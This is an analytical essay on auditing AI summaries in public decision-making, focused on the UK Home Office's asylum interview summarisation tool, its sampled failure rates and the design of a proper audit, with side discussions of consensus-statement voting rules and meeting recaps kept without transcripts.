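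Suppose a model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51% of voters slightly prefer the insulting statement and regard the neutral ones as interchangeable, the Schulze method elects it. Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that lets a group block such a statement. A group $T$ among $n$ voters can block statement $a$ if all its members prefer every statement in some set $S$ to $a$, and

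$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the model's next statement comes from $S$, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error. With $\epsilon$ at zero, a group of 30% can block a statement if it prefers more than 70% of what the model would write to that statement. In the example, a 30% minority prefers 99% of the statements to the insult, so it can easily block it. A group of 10% has to prefer more than 90%, so it can block only the statements it likes least. The rule protects small groups from hostile statements but doesn't guarantee them a mention.

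Chooi and colleagues tested the Schulze method on simulated voters, which were personas generated by ChatGPT, and found that it sometimes chose statements that did poorly by this standard. Statements that a language model had written to find common ground did well, but only when the model was suited to the population. Because the voters were simulated, it is unclear how often real groups would face the problem.

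Tessler and colleagues answer some of these objections by saying that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that participants can reject whatever the system proposes. They also argue that the election makes the choice of rule visible, so an organiser who wants to protect minorities can replace the rule. At the GovLab event, Tessler accepted that the method is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with discussion between people. He and Bakker acknowledged that such a system could favour majority opinions.

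The first answer is the most useful for consultations, but the 2024 experiment doesn't test it, because its statements mostly expressed shared views. A future experiment could tell the system to report both agreement and disagreement, then ask each participant whether the report described their side correctly.

The problem may be worse in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking endorsement from many people could write short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two more rounds. This lets people check their own table's statement, but a view held by only one person at each table could still disappear, as it can when a system merges batches of comments.

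### Asking contributors to check a summary

A consultation team can borrow the critique without the search for agreement. After drafting the summary, the team sends it to contributors and asks separately whether it reports what they said, what is wrong or missing, and whether they approve of it. For a faulty summary of the bus-lane comments, some invented replies might be:

| Contributor | Does it report what you said? | What is wrong or missing? | Do you approve of the summary? |
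|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi driver | Yes | Nothing | No, it makes the lane sound popular |
| Cyclist | No | I support the lane only if bikes can use it | Yes |
| Retired resident | No | I said quieter, not cleaner air | Yes |

If the team had asked people only whether they approved of the summary, it would have tried to please the taxi driver, whose view the summary reported correctly, and would have missed the two real errors.

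The contributors who reply won't be typical, because people with time, confidence and a strong opinion are more likely to check a summary, and those it left out may stop reading before they notice. The team could therefore invite a random sample, plus people whose comments score low on an embedding measure of coverage, and follow up with those who don't reply. Contributors also differ in how much an error could harm them. An asylum applicant, who may have a legal right to correct the record, has much more reason to check every sentence than someone who wrote one line about a bus lane.

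Some people may use a correction to gain influence rather than to fix an error. Tessler and colleagues note that their system relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that repeated use could teach some of them to manipulate it. For example, a cyclist who called bike access a preference could later claim to have made it an absolute condition. The team can limit this by comparing each correction with the original comment and listing new arguments separately.

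Checking also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that take part on people's behalf. This could help people who would otherwise drop out, but a representative that approves a summary for someone is another AI intermediary, so the team would need to know how often the person agrees with it before counting its approval.

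## Checking summaries in live official use

Asylum applicants in the UK can't check the AI summaries of their interviews. Since April 2026, all caseworkers at the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker uses the summary to get to know the case, then decides whether the applicant receives protection.

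### A pilot without the worst summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the Asylum Case Summarisation tool in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first pilot and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it each time. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that the others took about 72 minutes.

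In a survey after the first pilot, 77% of users said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% is probably six caseworkers.

Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This comparison is reassuring about summaries that have passed a specialist's check, but it can't show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one, because the specialists had already removed those. The Home Office warned that the pilots were small, and recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any wider rollout.

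### The rollout and the Home Office's position

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The next day Alex Norris, the minister responsible, said in an answer to Parliament that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He said regular quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted. The Home Office was also setting up ongoing evaluation and a way for staff to report problems, he said, as it had for a related tool that searches information about applicants' home countries.

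Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, spent six months investigating both tools with the help of two members of Parliament. Its October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, identifies their model as GPT-4o. According to the report, specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and the Home Office refused to release its prompts and has no plans for an independent audit. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit.

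The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that a model has summarised their interview. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed this in an August letter quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). In an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister explained that the department doesn't give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that AI hadn't changed this. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the department was probably acting unlawfully, and pointed to possible data protection breaches if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries. Applicants could use the opinion's arguments to challenge decisions, although it isn't a ruling.

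### What 45 failures in 203 checks can show

The Home Office has not published its sampling results as an evaluation, so the figures here come from others' reports of its replies to information requests. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries after the rollout, that 22% failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Illingworth reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first stage, which leaves 19 summaries with no reported result.

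If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the Wilson interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the failure rate in the sample, $n$ is the number of summaries checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 45 failures in 203, the range is 17% to 28%. Other readings of the same figures give other ranges:

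| Reading | Failures | Rate | Range if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| First assessment, without the 19 unexplained summaries | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19–31% |
| Second assessment overrules the first | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11–20% |

The last row is the most favourable to the Home Office, and may be too favourable. Summaries went to the second stage only if they had failed or someone had flagged them, so that stage could correct wrongful fails but would rarely catch wrongful passes.

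How the summaries were selected matters more than any of these differences. If the specialists picked long and difficult interviews, or summaries that caseworkers had complained about, the true rate could be well below 17%. If they picked straightforward cases, it could be above 28%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for biased selection. Without random selection, the result shows only that at least 45 summaries failed.

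The live results and the pilot's 9%, which Open Rights Group contrasts, measure different things. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries for missing information. Illingworth reports that in live use, a summary fails if the specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score. A specialist could still judge a summary not useful because of a serious omission, but the rule doesn't require this, so a summary that leaves out a death threat could pass.

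The 0.3% is an estimate, because the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. It comes from dividing 203 by roughly 70,000, the estimated number of cases the department handled in those four months. The small share also doesn't by itself make the sample weak. If chosen at random, 203 summaries would give almost as precise an estimate for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000.

The share matters because no specialist looked at the rest. At a failure rate of 22%, about 15,500 failing summaries would have reached caseworkers without a warning. According to Illingworth, the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports over four months. That would be fewer than one report for every 2,000 failures. Either the failure rate in the sample is much higher than the true rate, or caseworkers seldom notice bad summaries, or they notice and don't report them.

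### Whether caseworkers can catch the errors

The Home Office's main safeguard is the caseworker, who has to read the transcript as well as the summary. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. But the pilot recorded only how long caseworkers said they took, so we can't tell whether they read faster or read less.

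None of the 11 caseworkers the Home Office interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people may be poor judges of what influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews, participants mostly said they trusted the reviews more. The AI summary was in fact the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Deciding an asylum claim involves more careful reading, so the effect may be smaller there, but caseworkers' own impressions are weak evidence that the summary had no influence.

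A wrong summary can also interfere with what a reader already knows. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, September 2026) reports an experiment in which people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and then read an AI-generated summary of it. The following details come from SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The car approached a stop sign in one version of the video and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read a summary with either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Of the 328 participants in the analysis, those with an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, and those with a misleading one did so 44.8% of the time.

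The experiment apparently had no group that read nothing, so the accurate summary may have helped some people as much as the misleading one hurt others. Suppose a share $f$ of the readers answered from the summary, and the rest answered from memory with accuracy $a$:

$$f + (1-f)\,a = 0.836 \qquad (1-f)\,a = 0.448$$

Then $f$ is 0.39 and $a$ is 0.73. On this simple model, about four readers in ten followed the text, whichever sign it named. The test can't show whether their memories had changed or they merely trusted the text over a faint memory, but an auditor would get the wrong answer either way. Khusainov (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, reports that the effect persisted whether people thought a human or an AI had written the summary, so an "AI-generated" label may offer little protection.

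The researchers edited the misleading summaries to insert the wrong sign, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary AI errors mislead people. In a separate test of the models' own errors, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the two clips, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Describing video is harder for these models than condensing a transcript, and two short animations are a tiny sample.

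A road sign in a 25-second clip is also easier to forget than one's own opinion. A summary is unlikely to convince the cyclist that they had opposed the bus lane. A faulty summary can more easily change someone's memory of dates, the order of events or other people's exact words, and an asylum decision can depend on these details. Users in the Home Office pilot described the summary as a refresher. A caseworker who conducted the interview and then refreshes their memory from a faulty summary is in much the same position as the experiment's participants.

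Someone who was present should write down what they remember, or reread the original, before they see the summary. Asking them afterwards whether it "looks right" may lead them to recall the summary instead of what was said.

Even a caseworker with a perfect memory sees only one case at a time. If summaries of interviews in one language omit twice as many facts as summaries of interviews in other languages, the caseworker can't detect that difference from any single case. Najera and colleagues cite a 2022 critique by Green, who argues that human oversight is not enough when the overseers aren't equipped to detect errors in the overall distribution.

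### Designing a live audit

An audit that could find such patterns starts with a random sample. To estimate a failure rate of about 20% to within three percentage points, the auditors need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.03^2} \approx 683$$

summaries, or about 1% of 70,000. If two specialists spend 72 minutes each on every transcript, the marking takes about 1,640 hours. Over 70,000 cases, a saving of 23 minutes per case comes to about 26,800 hours. The audit would use up roughly 6% of the time saved, assuming the saving from the pilot holds in live use. Cost is therefore a poor reason to check only 203.

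A random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 5% of interviews are in a particular language, a sample of 203 will include about ten of them, and even if all ten pass, the true failure rate for that language could be as high as 26%. The auditors should therefore take extra samples where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as very long interviews, and weight the results:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

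Here $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of all summaries and $\hat{p}_h$ is its failure rate in the sample. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 summaries are high-risk, and the auditors check 200 of those and 200 of the rest. If 60 high-risk summaries and 20 others fail, the overall estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. Pooling the 400 without weighting would give 20%.

The marking scheme should be public, and it should state which faults fail a summary outright. Some invented answers show why a general score for consistency isn't enough:

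| Applicant's answer | Summary | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| I think the men were police, but they had no uniforms. | Police officers came to the applicant's home. | Lost hedge |
| They came in March. In June they came back and took my brother. | Men came to the applicant's home in March. | Omission |
| My cousin was in the party. I went to two meetings. | The applicant was a party member. | Wrong attribution |

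Each summary sentence is close to what the applicant said, but any of the three could seriously damage their case. If the applicant later says they weren't sure who the men were, a caseworker who remembers "police officers" from the summary may think the story has changed.

Two specialists should mark each summary without seeing each other's marks, and the audit should report their kappa. Because of the memory effect, both should read the transcript and list its most important facts before they open the summary. They can also use that list to check for omissions. A third specialist can settle disagreements, including cases where only one of the two passed the summary.

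Linking each summary sentence to the passage behind it would make checking much faster. The tool's designers left references out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some caseworkers told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result. Linking can be done at scale. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system and dashboard for extracting evidence from 4,325 responses to an EU consultation on digital fairness. Links mostly help readers catch added content, because they can see at once that the passage doesn't support the sentence. To help readers find omissions, the software should also highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence links to.

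The auditors also need the original transcript, the prompt, the model version and settings, and the summary as the caseworker saw it. Without the prompt, they can't rerun the case after a change or tell whether the model or its instructions caused a fault. Illingworth reconstructed a prompt and ran it a hundred times, but a reconstruction can't show what the department's own prompt would produce. Publishing the prompt would let outsiders test it on invented interviews without exposing anyone's personal data.

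Finally, the applicant should see the summary and be able to correct it. Applicants are already allowed to correct the interview record, and they know better than any specialist what the summary has left out. Making corrections would take time and often require an interpreter, and some applicants would add new facts instead of fixing errors. Caseworkers could record those new facts separately. Corrections would also give a second estimate of the failure rate, though a biased one, because applicants with good legal help would probably correct more.

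### Recaps that leave no transcript

All of this depends on someone keeping the original. Microsoft (2026) told administrators of its meeting software, Teams, that it would offer AI recaps of meetings without saving a transcript or recording, with worldwide release scheduled for the second half of October. The AI works from the live meeting, and Teams stores only the recap. It stays in the organiser's files for 120 days by default, but the organiser can delete it sooner.

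Microsoft intends the feature for organisations whose policies limit or forbid keeping transcripts. The need is legitimate, since a full transcript can expose remarks that nobody meant to put on record. But without a transcript, an auditor can't calculate support or coverage after the meeting, or check whether the recap credits a promise to the wrong speaker, as recaps often do. The auditor could compare two recaps of the same meeting, but couldn't check either against what people said.

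The only remaining evidence is the memory of those who attended, and the recap may have altered that too. If a committee member remembers opposing a plan and the recap reports support, the member can't prove the error. If six colleagues have already read the recap, some of them may sincerely remember the member supporting the plan.

An organisation that can't keep transcripts indefinitely could keep them for 30 days under restricted access, have someone check a random sample of recaps against them, and then delete the transcripts. If even that is impossible, it can test the tool beforehand on staged meetings with full recordings. That would show the tool's general error rate but wouldn't help settle a dispute about a particular meeting. When a meeting decides someone's rights or job, having a person take minutes and read the decisions aloud before everyone leaves produces a better record.

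### Human summaries as a baseline

Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a 22% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often their own summaries would fail the same test. The Home Office pilot didn't measure this, because its comparison group worked from transcripts without a summary.

A blind trial would directly test whether the AI tool summarises less faithfully than a caseworker. Suppose each summarises the same 200 transcripts to the same length, and specialists mark the 400 summaries without knowing who wrote which. If only the AI summary fails for 30 transcripts and only the caseworker's fails for 14, McNemar's test gives (30 − 14)²/(30 + 14) = 5.8. This is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the tool is probably worse. The trial should also count each kind of fault, because the two can fail equally often but in different ways. For example, a hurried caseworker might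 leave out a minor incident, while a model might drop an "I think" and report a belief as fact.

The same design would suit Consult, the UK government's tool for consultations. Officials could sort a sample of responses into themes by hand, and reviewers could compare both sets of themes with the original responses without knowing which set came from the tool. The further testing planned before Consult's wider release would be a good time to do this.

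*Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) notes that the Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines on AI in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued theirs. In Britain, immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can outline and summarise cases but not analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Barristers and AI experts quoted in the article consider current models unreliable and want close monitoring.

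An asylum claim could therefore go through two AI intermediaries, one before the first decision and another on appeal. The refusal letter could carry the first tool's omissions over to the tribunal's tool, so that tool and anyone who audits it should start again from the interview transcript.
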